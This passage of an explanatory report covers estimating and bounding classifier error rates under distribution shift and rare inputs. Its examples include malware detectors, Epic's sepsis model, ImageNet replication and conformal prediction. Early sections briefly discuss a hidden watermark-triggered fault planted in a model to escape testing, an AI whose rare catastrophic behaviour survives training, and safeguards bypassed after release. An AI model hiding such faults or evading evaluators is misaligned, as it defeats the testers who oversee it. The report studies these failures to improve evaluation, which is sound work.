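The post then states its research goal formally, as the "matching sampling principle". In the first version, an estimator $G$ receives the network's weights and a short explanation of the network's structure. In roughly the time it takes to run the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, it has to achieve

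$$\left(G-\mathbb{E}_x[M(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M(x)]$$

Here $M$ stands for the model and the detector together, so its average output is the failure probability. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an estimate from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The input $x$ is now a uniformly random string of bits, and the optimised $D$ no longer appears.

(This version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. The final version gives the network a second input, called the context, and asks for accuracy on average over random contexts. The Alignment Research Center explains that accuracy in every context would be too much to ask.)

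An estimator that only matched the accuracy of sampling would be too inaccurate for rare failures. If there is time for 10,000 runs and the true probability of failure is one in a million, the formula allows an error of one in 100,000, ten times that probability. The Center expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

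The obvious objection is that the formal statement leaves out the adversary. The opening scheme searches for the inputs most likely to cause harm, while the formal statement fixes the input distribution in advance. Someone who hides a fault in a model needs to know only one thing about real use that the tester doesn't, such as a watermark that appears on customers' pictures but not on test pictures. Random bits almost never form that watermark, so an estimate of the misclassification rate on random bits could be accurate and still not reveal the fault.

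A footnote in the post contains a reply. Random bits can be turned into realistic inputs by a generator, and the generator can count as the first part of the model. If a generator $g$ turns random bits $u$ into pictures with distribution $P$, then

$$\Pr_u[\,h(g(u))\text{ is wrong}\,]=R_P$$

The principle applies to any distribution that a computer can sample, which answers the complaint that it applies only to meaningless inputs. But someone still has to choose $P$, now by building the generator. For the picture classifier in the earlier sections, the result would still depend mainly on how many snow pictures the generator produces. A generator whose builder has never seen the watermark will hardly ever produce it.

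The reply also covers less than the opening scheme was meant to cover. A generator is a program that people can run, so it can produce the factors of RSA-2048 only by luck. If it outputs random 1,024-bit numbers, the probability of producing them is about $10^{-308}$.

There is also a practical difficulty, because a good picture generator is itself a trained neural network, and the Center's strongest published results are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate the average output of such networks on Gaussian inputs without sampling. In one test, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their estimates had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. Plain sampling with the same computation would nearly always have returned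 zero. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem. Input distributions known only through examples are another open problem, and adding a trained generator to the model avoids it only by requiring an analysis of a trained network.

### Learning the distribution from examples

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), researcher Michael Winer writes that someone has to measure the distribution of real inputs, because nobody can work out from a model how often people ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice. He says ARC has spent very little time on this part of its plan.

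He proposes learning the input distribution from samples and using structural analysis only for the model. In his simplest case, the inputs are Gaussian with known variance, and the analyst estimates the mean from samples. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true mean is 0 and the classifier misclassifies inputs above 4. The true error probability is then 0.003%. A thousand inputs will probably include no errors, but the analyst can use them to estimate the mean to within about 0.03, and therefore the error probability to within about 13%.

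The gain comes from assuming a Gaussian. If the inputs follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, the error probability is 0.17%, which is 55 times higher than under the Gaussian. A thousand inputs would be enough to detect that mistake, but not to detect a rare extra component of the kind Schwarzer and Niekum constructed, which can lie beyond the boundary and multiply the error probability just as much.

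Winer argues that the model and the data should be treated differently because training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nature has not optimised the data. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples. The exception should also cover anyone who chooses an input to cause an error, since that person is part of the process that produces the data.

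### An attacker who can pick any input

Suppose a classifier takes 64-bit strings as input and mislabels one in a million of them. About 18 trillion inputs are then mislabelled, and an attacker who can find and submit any one of them succeeds every time. A misclassification probability a thousand times lower would still leave about 18 billion such inputs.

The probability therefore gives no protection against an attacker who can pick any allowed input. A proof that the classifier makes no errors on the allowed inputs would help, but the available proofs cover small regions around particular pictures. Wang and colleagues tested a photo classifier that was nearly always right under uniform noise but got every picture wrong once an attacker could choose the noise.

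Real attackers are weaker than this, because they have to find the error first. If the only bad input contains the factors of RSA-2048, no one can find it today. But a tester who relies on this has to judge what others will be able to find, perhaps years later and with more resources than the red team had. The Alignment Research Center notes that people often bypass AI systems' safeguards shortly after release.

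### An attacker who can only sample

A much weaker attacker can only draw inputs at random from some distribution and hope. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$, an attacker who draws inputs independently from the distribution has a 0.1% chance of finding at least one misclassified input in 1,000 tries, 9.5% in 100,000, 63% in a million and 95% in three million. The rule of three uses the same calculation to bound the error rate at about $3/n$, with 95% confidence, after $n$ tests without an error.

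The same formula applies to a system that fails at random, without any attacker. The Alignment Research Center mentions an AI that behaves catastrophically with a constant probability, low enough to get through training but high enough to matter over long use. If that probability is one in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the behaviour, and a billion uses lead to about 1,000 failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the same projection, multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries. It describes this as a first approximation that doesn't model adaptive or adversarial behaviour.

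The expected number of failures is correct even if the tries depend on each other, as long as each fails with probability $p$, but the 63% figure requires independence. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same picture, so a million copies of one picture count as a single try. A language model that samples its words at random may succeed on the first attempt at a prompt and fail on the second. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude systems whose tasks depend on each other through memory or tool use, because their formula for a run without failures also assumes independence.

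A small probability does help against this attacker, as does a limit on the number of tries. To keep the chance of success below 1% over a million tries, $p$ has to be about $10^{-8}$ or less. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300 million tests without a failure. If the operator can limit the attacker to 1,000 tries, $p = 10^{-5}$ is low enough, and showing that takes only about 300,000 tests without a failure. The limit has to apply to all attackers together, since 1,000 attackers with 1,000 tries each make a million tries.

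These tests must also come from the attacker's distribution, which the tester doesn't choose. If each red-team attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding and each of the attacker's attempts is 1,000 times as likely to succeed, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. A cap on the density ratio between the two distributions would limit this advantage, but an attacker has no reason to respect one. Logs from before the attack don't help set a cap, because they record what users sent when nobody was trying to cause an error, or when earlier attackers were trying something else.

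## How much have error rates changed when classifiers met new inputs?

Inputs also change without any attacker, and the simplest change is in how common each class is. Suppose a malware detector misses 20% of malicious files and flags 1% of clean files by mistake. If a share $\pi$ of all files is malicious, its misclassification probability is

$$R = 0.20\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi)$$

The malware classifier's overall error rate is 1.19% when 1% of files are malicious, 2.9% at 10% and 10.5% at 50%. Only the proportion of malicious files changes (pure label shift), so anyone who knows the error rates on malicious and benign files can calculate the overall rate in advance for any mix. A vendor who tested at 1% malware and promised an error rate below 1.5% would break that promise once malware exceeded 2.6% of files.

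Malware researchers usually report a different number, the F1 score. It combines recall (the share of malware that the detector catches) with precision (the share of flagged files that really are malware), and 1 is a perfect score. For the same detector, it moves the other way:

| Malicious share | Misclassification probability | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.19% | 45% | 0.57 |
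| 10% | 2.9% | 90% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 10.5% | 99% | 0.88 |

A test set with too much malware therefore makes this detector look worse by error rate and better by F1.

### Malware from the wrong year

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) checked how much the choice of input distribution had inflated the reported performance of published malware detectors. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and rebuilt or reran two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid.

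MaMaDroid was trained on Android apps from 2014, 90% of them malicious, and tested on later apps. Its F1 score was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious but 0.30 when 10% were, with only the class mix changed between the two tests. Even the 0.96 is barely better than the 0.95 a program would score on that test by calling every app malicious. The shift in class mix was foreseeable, since estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, while MaMaDroid's best published score, 0.99, came from a test with 86%.

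Researchers often test malware detectors by shuffling all their apps, training on nine tenths and testing on the rest. This ignores when the apps appeared, so a detector can train on malware related to the samples in the test set. With 10% malware throughout, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83 under this method. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the same two detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

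Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in a longer paper also called *TESSERACT*, extended the dataset to 259,230 apps and its coverage to the end of 2018. Drebin and a deep-learning version of it scored 0.85 and 0.84 on shuffled apps. When trained only on apps from 2014, they averaged 0.50 and 0.49 over the next 48 months. Drebin's average was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. The earlier study had found that deep learning held up better over two years, but that advantage was gone after four.

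At 10% malware, an F1 score of 0.85 on shuffled apps means that the detector mislabels about 2.6% to 3.5% of them, depending on how its errors divide between false alarms and missed malware. Over the four later years, Drebin raised 3,201 false alarms and missed 13,251 malicious apps. Together with its average recall, these counts imply an error rate of roughly 7.5%, which is two to three times the rate on shuffled apps but below the roughly 10% that would result from labeling every app clean.

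Kan and colleagues also tried to improve Drebin by changing the share of malware in its training data. With 55% malware, its average F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.51, but its total errors rose from 16,452 to 22,462. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss malware than to block a clean app.

Both studies call the change over time "concept drift". In this report's terms it is mainly covariate shift, because new families of malware appeared while each app's correct label stayed the same. Label shift explains little of the change, because the researchers kept malware at 8% to 12% of each month's apps. The detectors' published scores were averages with no stated bound for future apps, so no bound was violated. But a confidence bound computed from more than 200,000 shuffled apps would have been only a fraction of a percentage point above the measured error rate, and the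 error rate on later apps would have far exceeded it.

Everyone could foresee that new malware would appear, but not what it would look like. Testing the detectors on apps in date order would have shown roughly how fast their performance was declining. But the clean and malicious test apps need to come from the same period. When Pendlebury and colleagues took them from different periods, Drebin's score rose from 0.58 to 0.77, perhaps because it had partly learned to tell old apps from new ones. In the larger study, the same mismatch lowered its score from 0.47 to 0.30. As with the forecasts for toxic prompts, it is hard to predict whether the result will be too high or too low.

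### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 to develop it.

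Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alarm threshold used in the study, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases and raised alarms for 6,971 patients, most of whom didn't have sepsis.

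That makes 7,837 errors, or 20.4% of hospitalisations. A model that never raised an alarm would have been wrong only 6.6% of the time. (It would also have been useless, because missing a case of sepsis is far worse than checking a healthy patient.)

Label shift can't explain the fall in AUC, because AUC compares one patient from each class and so doesn't depend on how common the classes are. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh points instead to the definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated onset by when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since the two sides were measuring different things.

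The change of definition is concept shift, as this report uses the term. A hospital could have foreseen the problem by asking how Epic had defined sepsis.

The patients differed too. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. The AUCs at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83. This is close to a violated bound, but the interval was for AUC, not the misclassification probability, and it described only the three sites where Epic had tested the model.

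The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital study, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The two worst sites, at 0.54 and 0.56, also had the most sepsis, at about 12% of admissions. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. This is covariate shift, and a hospital with a large cancer ward can anticipate it. Patel and colleagues recommend running such a model silently on local patients before anyone acts on its alarms.

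Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each first tuned the model to their own records. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan fell slightly below that range. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same study, which used yet another definition of sepsis.

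Error rates still varied widely between sites. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, the published figures imply that the new version misclassified about 18% of encounters at Michigan and just under 5% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught there from 60% to 42%.

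Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. At the threshold Epic suggests for a first evaluation, their results imply an error rate of about 1.2% for patients under 34 and 32% for patients over 69. The average of 13% is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate at a hospital with mostly elderly patients.

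The main finding of one sepsis prediction study is that the AUC depended on what counted as one input. The first analysis used a single score for each hospital stay, and the AUC was 0.86. That score was the highest of the whole stay for patients without sepsis, and the highest of the eight hours before onset for patients who developed it. The second analysis used a score for every hour of every stay, so a three-day stay counted about seventy times instead of once. Each score was checked against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and the AUC dropped to 0.62.

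Weighting explains only part of the difference between the two analyses, which use the same patients and labels. The first also uses knowledge of when sepsis began to decide which scores to keep, which Tuttle and colleagues argue overstates the model's performance. The second is closer to what a nurse experiences, with about 24 false alarms for every correct one, compared with 6 in the first.

### New photographs of the same things

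The effects of different changes at a hospital are hard to separate. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to keep everything the same by repeating the process that had produced the ImageNet test pictures. They collected 10,000 new pictures from the same website and a similar period, and asked crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. They also made a new test set of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10.

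Every classifier did worse. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, about as much as researchers had gained in the previous five years. The table gives four of the results as error rates:

| Test set | Classifier | Original pictures | New pictures | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (best) | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
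| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.3 |

Recht and colleagues point out that more accurate classifiers lost fewer percentage points of accuracy on new inputs. But their error rates grew by a larger factor because they started lower. That factor would matter to someone who had relied on a 1.6% error rate.

The bound on PNASNet's error rate failed when applied to new pictures. The 95% confidence interval for its original error rate ended at 17.5%, ten percentage points below its error rate on the new pictures. Chance can't explain that gap, because even a 99.99% interval for 10,000 pictures extends at most two points either way.

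Overuse of the test set does not seem to explain the higher error rates on new pictures. Researchers had compared classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for years and may have chosen designs that happened to suit them, which should have made recent classifiers gain less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures went with 1.1 points on the new ones, or 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the classifiers barely changed.

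The remaining explanation is a difference between the two distributions. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels, so a slight difference in how people had filtered the pictures was probably enough to cause the drop. The correct labels and the list of classes stayed the same, so the difference is a covariate shift. If this shift caused the whole drop, the bounds from the earlier section imply that the total variation distance between the old and new pictures is at least about 0.11 and the Hellinger distance at least about 0.09.

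I doubt anyone could have foreseen the size of this shift. The new test set's creators tried hard to avoid one and called the original distributions "astonishingly hard" to replicate.

These classifiers date from the 2010s. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that newer designs, such as vision transformers, have since changed what counts as standard performance on many visual tasks. Researchers still use the 2019 test set, now often together with harder ones. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) tests networks on both the 2019 set and ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because a standard classifier mislabels them, and reports the share of its original accuracy that each network keeps. By that measure, PNASNet kept 87% of its original accuracy on the 2019 set, and AlexNet kept 78%.

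*Later Is Better* (2026) reports accuracies on ImageNet-A of 49.7% for one vision transformer, 47.3% for a version of CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, and 18.7% for a smaller transformer. All three designs are several years old. ImageNet-A contains pictures chosen for being difficult, so these error rates of 50% to 81% don't estimate how often the models would fail on ordinary photographs.

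The same study compares two ways of saving computation by discarding parts of a picture inside the network. On pictures like those from training, their error rates differed by at most 0.24 percentage points. On ImageNet-A, one method's error rate was 1.2 to 2.6 points lower for all five networks tested.

The confidence of newer classifiers may be a better guide to when they are wrong. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) measures calibration error, the gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. On the 2019 pictures, this gap grew for older classifiers but shrank by 0.022 to 0.037 for current ones. The gap can shrink even when errors increase, because a classifier that was underconfident on the old pictures could become better calibrated by losing accuracy on the new ones.

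### Estimating the shift while the classifier runs

In all these cases people discovered the higher error rate by labelling new inputs. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, try to estimate it without labels. They divide inputs into two regions, familiar and shifted, and measure the classifier's accuracy in each beforehand. During use, a second program guesses which region each input belongs to. If $s$ is the share of shifted inputs, then

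$$\text{accuracy} = (1-s)\,A_{\text{familiar}} + s\,A_{\text{shifted}}$$

This is again a weighted sum, with one weight that the system keeps updating.

The second program, called a detector, makes mistakes, so its raw count of shifted inputs is biased. Let $t$ be the share of recent inputs that it flags, TPR the share of shifted inputs that it flags, and TNR the share of familiar inputs that it correctly leaves alone. The corrected estimate is

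$$\hat s = \frac{t-(1-\text{TNR})}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1}$$

Suppose a detector flags 90% of shifted pictures and 10% of familiar ones. If it flags 26% of all inputs, the estimated share of shifted pictures is $\hat s = (0.26-0.1)/0.8 = 0.2$. A classifier that gets 91% of familiar pictures and 31% of shifted ones right then has an estimated accuracy of 79%. Its estimated error rate is 21%, compared with 9% on the original test.

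Those two accuracies are real measurements from a network that identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras, tested at familiar and new camera locations. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues used five datasets with both familiar and new inputs. They trained ResNet-101, a 2015 design, on four of them and a different network on the fifth, which contains images of bowel polyps. The last column gives the best detector's average of true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), where guessing would score 0.5.

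| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, shifted | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new camera locations | 91% | 31% | 0.89 |
| Objects in new surroundings | 94% | 24–27% | 0.90 |
| Office objects, new cameras | 39% | 5% | 0.89 |
| Household objects, new picture styles | 40% | 11–30% | 0.61 |
| Polyps, other hospitals' images | 87% | 33–74% | 0.75 |

These drops are far larger than those on the new ImageNet pictures, partly because each ResNet-101 except the one for animals was trained on only one kind of setting. The two office and household networks also performed poorly even before the shift. The shifts are mostly covariate shift, and the researchers knew about them in advance because they built them into the experiment.

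They then simulated use by mixing familiar and shifted pictures in varying proportions. The estimated accuracy was typically within 0.01 to 0.1 of the true accuracy, although the paper's conclusion gives a less favourable figure, with errors "upwards of 0.1". They compared the new method with simply assuming that accuracy would stay the same as on familiar pictures. The new method was usually no better when shifted pictures were rare, but its error was often ten times smaller when they were common.

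An estimation error of 0.1 is ten percentage points, so the method can show that a classifier misclassifies many inputs but can't support a claim that it errs on fewer than one in a thousand. It also estimates the error rate without giving an upper bound. The reported errors average over tests on single pictures and on batches of up to 64, so they only partly concern the chance of mislabelling one picture. A batch counted as correct if its accuracy was no worse than that of the worst 1% of familiar batches.

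The correction becomes sensitive to small errors when the detector is weak. For household objects, the denominator is only 0.22, so a change of one percentage point in the share of flagged pictures moves the estimated share of shifted pictures by about 4.5 points. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues found that detectors with an average above roughly 0.75 usually estimated that share to within 0.1. Batches that mixed familiar and shifted pictures made the results much worse.

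Even with a good detector, $A_{\text{shifted}}$ has to be measured on labelled images that resemble the future ones. The polyp network classified 74% of images correctly in one outside collection and 33% in another. A hospital that calibrated the method on the first collection and then received only images like the second would overestimate the network's accuracy by 41 percentage points, even if the detector flagged every image correctly.

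## Can new data restore a bound after the inputs change?

A hospital in that position still has its old labelled images and collects new, unlabelled ones every day. If the new images differ from the old only in how common each kind is, the hospital can reuse its old test results by weighting them differently. Otherwise it needs an assumption about the change, or correct labels for some of the new images.

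### Reweighting old test results

Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ turns the misclassification probability under $Q$ into an average under $P$:

$$R_Q = \int 1_E(x)\,q(x)\,dx = \int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,1_E(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,1_E(X)]$$

The old tests came from $P$, so the analyst can use them to estimate this average. The analyst multiplies each result (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) by the density ratio of its input, then averages the products. Wu and Hilton used the same importance weighting for rare outputs, but they could choose a sampling distribution that made those outputs common. The analyst here can't choose the distribution because the old tests have already been drawn.

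Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, require that $Q$ produce no input that was impossible under $P$, and that the analyst know the density ratio and an upper limit on it. If the ratio depends only on the input, as it does here, the change must also be a covariate shift, because an old result is uninformative about an input whose correct label has changed.

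The formula still produces an estimate when the first condition fails, with no warning that anything is wrong. If trams appear in 5% of the new pictures and in none of the old ones, the old test results include no pictures with trams, so the estimate is calculated as if the classifier made no errors on that 5%.

In the three-region example of day, night and snow pictures, the 1,000 test results come from the old 90/9/1% mixture, and the new mixture is 60/30/10%.

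| Region | Tests | Expected errors | Density ratio | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Night | 90 | 1.8 | 3.33 | 6 |
| Snow | 10 | 3 | 10 | 30 |

The weighted errors add up to 36.6 per 1,000 tests, or 3.66%, which is correct. But 82% of that estimate comes from about ten snow pictures, and one more error among them would raise it by a percentage point. About one in twenty sets of 1,000 tests would include no snow errors, and the estimates from those sets would average about 0.66%. Extra snow tests planned before deployment would have prevented this.

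### How many tests are left

A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)^2]}$$

In the example, the average squared ratio is $0.6^2/0.9 + 0.3^2/0.09 + 0.1^2/0.01 = 2.4$, so 1,000 old tests are worth about 417.

Even the effective sample size of 417 overstates the precision of the error estimate, because it depends only on the weights, and the errors here are concentrated where the weights are largest. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Labelling 110 to 120 pictures from the new mixture would give the same precision.

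The effective sample size shrinks quickly when many features of the input change at once. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) links effective sample size to Rényi divergence, a measure of distance that adds up over independent measurements. If 20 independent Gaussian measurements each move by half a standard deviation, the average squared ratio is $e^5 \approx 148$, and 1,000 tests have an effective sample size of about seven. This is a serious problem for images, because a new camera can change thousands of pixels.

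The error can shrink at the usual rate even when the ratio has no upper limit. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that the error of a weighted proportion halves with four times as many tests, the usual rate, exactly when the average squared ratio is finite. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example from the section on verified bounds, moving the mean by one standard deviation gives a ratio with no upper limit, but its average square is only 2.72, so 1,000 weighted tests are about as precise as 368 unweighted ones. Doubling the standard deviation instead makes the average square infinite. By Pournaderi's results for this case, halving the error then takes roughly 16 times as many tests.

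To get a guaranteed bound from a finite sample, Aldirawi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin proportional to the largest ratio. For 1,000 tests, a largest ratio of 10 and 95% confidence, the margin is 39 percentage points. Multiplying the ordinary bound by the largest ratio is a cruder method, but it gives a tighter bound here. With six errors in 1,000 tests, the limit on $R_P$ is about 1.2%, which gives 12% for $R_Q$.

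### Ratios that nobody knows exactly

In practice the analyst has to estimate the ratios. If there are only a few regions, counting the unlabelled pictures in each is enough. For more complicated inputs, the analyst can train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and calculate the ratios from its probabilities.

Aldirawi and colleagues show that wrong ratios can bias the estimated error rate by at most their average absolute error under $P$. Suppose snow makes up 10% of the new pictures, but the analyst believes it makes up 5% and assigns the other 5% to day. The bias can then be at most ten percentage points. It is actually 1.5 points, since the estimate averages 2.2% instead of 3.66%.

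Estimated ratios can work better than true ones. If 14 of the 1,000 old tests show snow instead of the expected ten, a weight of 10 for each gives snow too much influence. A weight based on the actual count, $0.1/0.014 \approx 7.1$, corrects for the excess. In the example, this makes the old tests equivalent to about 150 new ones. Pournaderi proves that such gains are possible when the analyst estimates the ratios partly from the test inputs.

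Capping the ratios also reduces the noise. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) justifies capping ratios learned by a neural network on the grounds that a large average squared ratio makes the weighted losses unstable. But capping biases the estimate downward, which is the unsafe direction. In the example, a cap of 5 nearly halves the standard error, to 1.0 percentage point, but lowers the average estimate from 3.66% to 2.16%.

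### Returning several labels

With conformal prediction, the classifier returns a set of labels instead of one. The set should contain the correct label with a stated frequency, such as 90%. The chance that the set misses the correct label replaces the misclassification probability.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled pictures that were not used in training, called the calibration set. The developer scores each picture as 1 minus the probability the network gave to its correct label, and takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new picture, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new picture comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among the scores, so the prediction set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time.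 This holds for any network, although a poor one needs larger prediction sets.

The argument about ranks fails when the distribution changes. Pournaderi credits Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) with the correction for covariate shift, which weights each calibration score in proportion to its density ratio. The new picture's correct label is unknown, so its weight is assigned to an infinitely high score. With 80 calibration pictures of average weight 1, a new snow picture of weight 10 has 11% of the total weight. This exceeds the permitted 10%, so the set has to include every label.

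Other versions don't need the ratios. They assume that the shift changes a share $\rho$ of the scores arbitrarily and the rest by at most $\eta$, and raise the threshold to allow for both. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* tests them on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. In each of 200 trials, the researchers calibrated on 1,000 clean pictures and evaluated on 49,000 corrupted ones. They wanted at least 90% of the prediction sets to contain the correct label for at least 90% of the random calibration sets.

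These are the results for the mildest motion blur:

| Correction | Sets with the correct label | Trials that reached 90% | Typical set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 |
| For the average over calibration sets | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 |
| For individual calibration sets | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 |

Without a correction, the method lost its guarantee under every shift. With Gaussian noise, the share of prediction sets containing the correct label fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the strongest. Even on clean pictures, the method had met the stricter requirement in only 55% of trials, because it guarantees 90% coverage only on average over calibration sets. The correction for individual calibration sets, which the researchers call the most robust, kept its guarantee for all three corruptions at the two mildest levels and lost it as severity increased. One variant declined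 more slowly, but often because it returned all 1,000 labels.

The researchers also helped the corrections by choosing $\rho = 0.02$ and $\eta = 0.002$ so that the correction for the average would reach 90% at the mildest severity. Checking this requires labelled corrupted pictures, and an operator who has those can calibrate on them directly.

It is hard to guess which shifts will matter. The same researchers predicted where cars would be six seconds later and drew a circle around each predicted position. Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the size of the errors. But circles calibrated on cars driving straight contained the actual positions of only 67% of the cars that turned.

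### A second classifier that disagrees

An operator may have many new inputs but no labels for them, and may not know how large the shift is. For this case, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the error rate by training a second classifier, which they call a critic.

Write $d_P(h,h')$ for the probability that classifiers $h$ and $h'$ give different labels to an input from $P$, and $d_Q(h,h')$ for the same under $Q$. The disagreement discrepancy is

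$$\Delta(h,h') = d_Q(h,h') - d_P(h,h')$$

If $h'$ is the correct labelling $f$, disagreement is just error, so $R_Q = R_P + \Delta(h,f)$. Nobody knows $f$ on the new inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train the critic to agree with $h$ on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones as much as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labelling, then

$$R_Q \le R_P + \Delta(h,h')$$

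A critic that can be any function gives no better bound than the distance bounds do. In the three-region example, it would agree with $h$ on day pictures and disagree on the rest. Its discrepancy would be 40% minus 10%, or 0.30, which is the total variation distance, so the bound would again be 30.6%. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only critics that are linear functions of the network's internal features or its final label scores. If no such critic can disagree with $h$ on the new inputs without also disagreeing on the old ones, they take this as evidence that $h$ is still mostly right.

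The bound is only "almost" provable because it assumes that the correct labelling has no larger discrepancy than the critic used to compute the bound. Nobody can check this without labels. The paper's argument for the assumption is that the critic is chosen to make a particular classifier fail, whereas the correct labels are not.

They also predicted that the assumption would fail with domain-adversarial training methods, which make old and new inputs look alike inside the network and so leave the critic few differences to use. In tests on 11 image datasets, critics based on the final scores gave a valid bound for 98.9% of shifts with ordinary training methods, but for only 75% with domain-adversarial ones. Four earlier methods that estimate the error rate rather than bound it gave estimates at or above the true rate for 12% to 30% of the shifts with ordinary training.

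The price is a loose bound, which differed from the true error rate by 15 percentage points on average. Part of that is an allowance for sampling error. With $n_P$ old and $n_Q$ new inputs and confidence $1-\delta$, the allowance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}}$$

At 99% confidence and with 10,000 inputs of each kind, it is 3.4 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 11.5 million inputs of each kind, so the method is no use for supporting a very low error rate.

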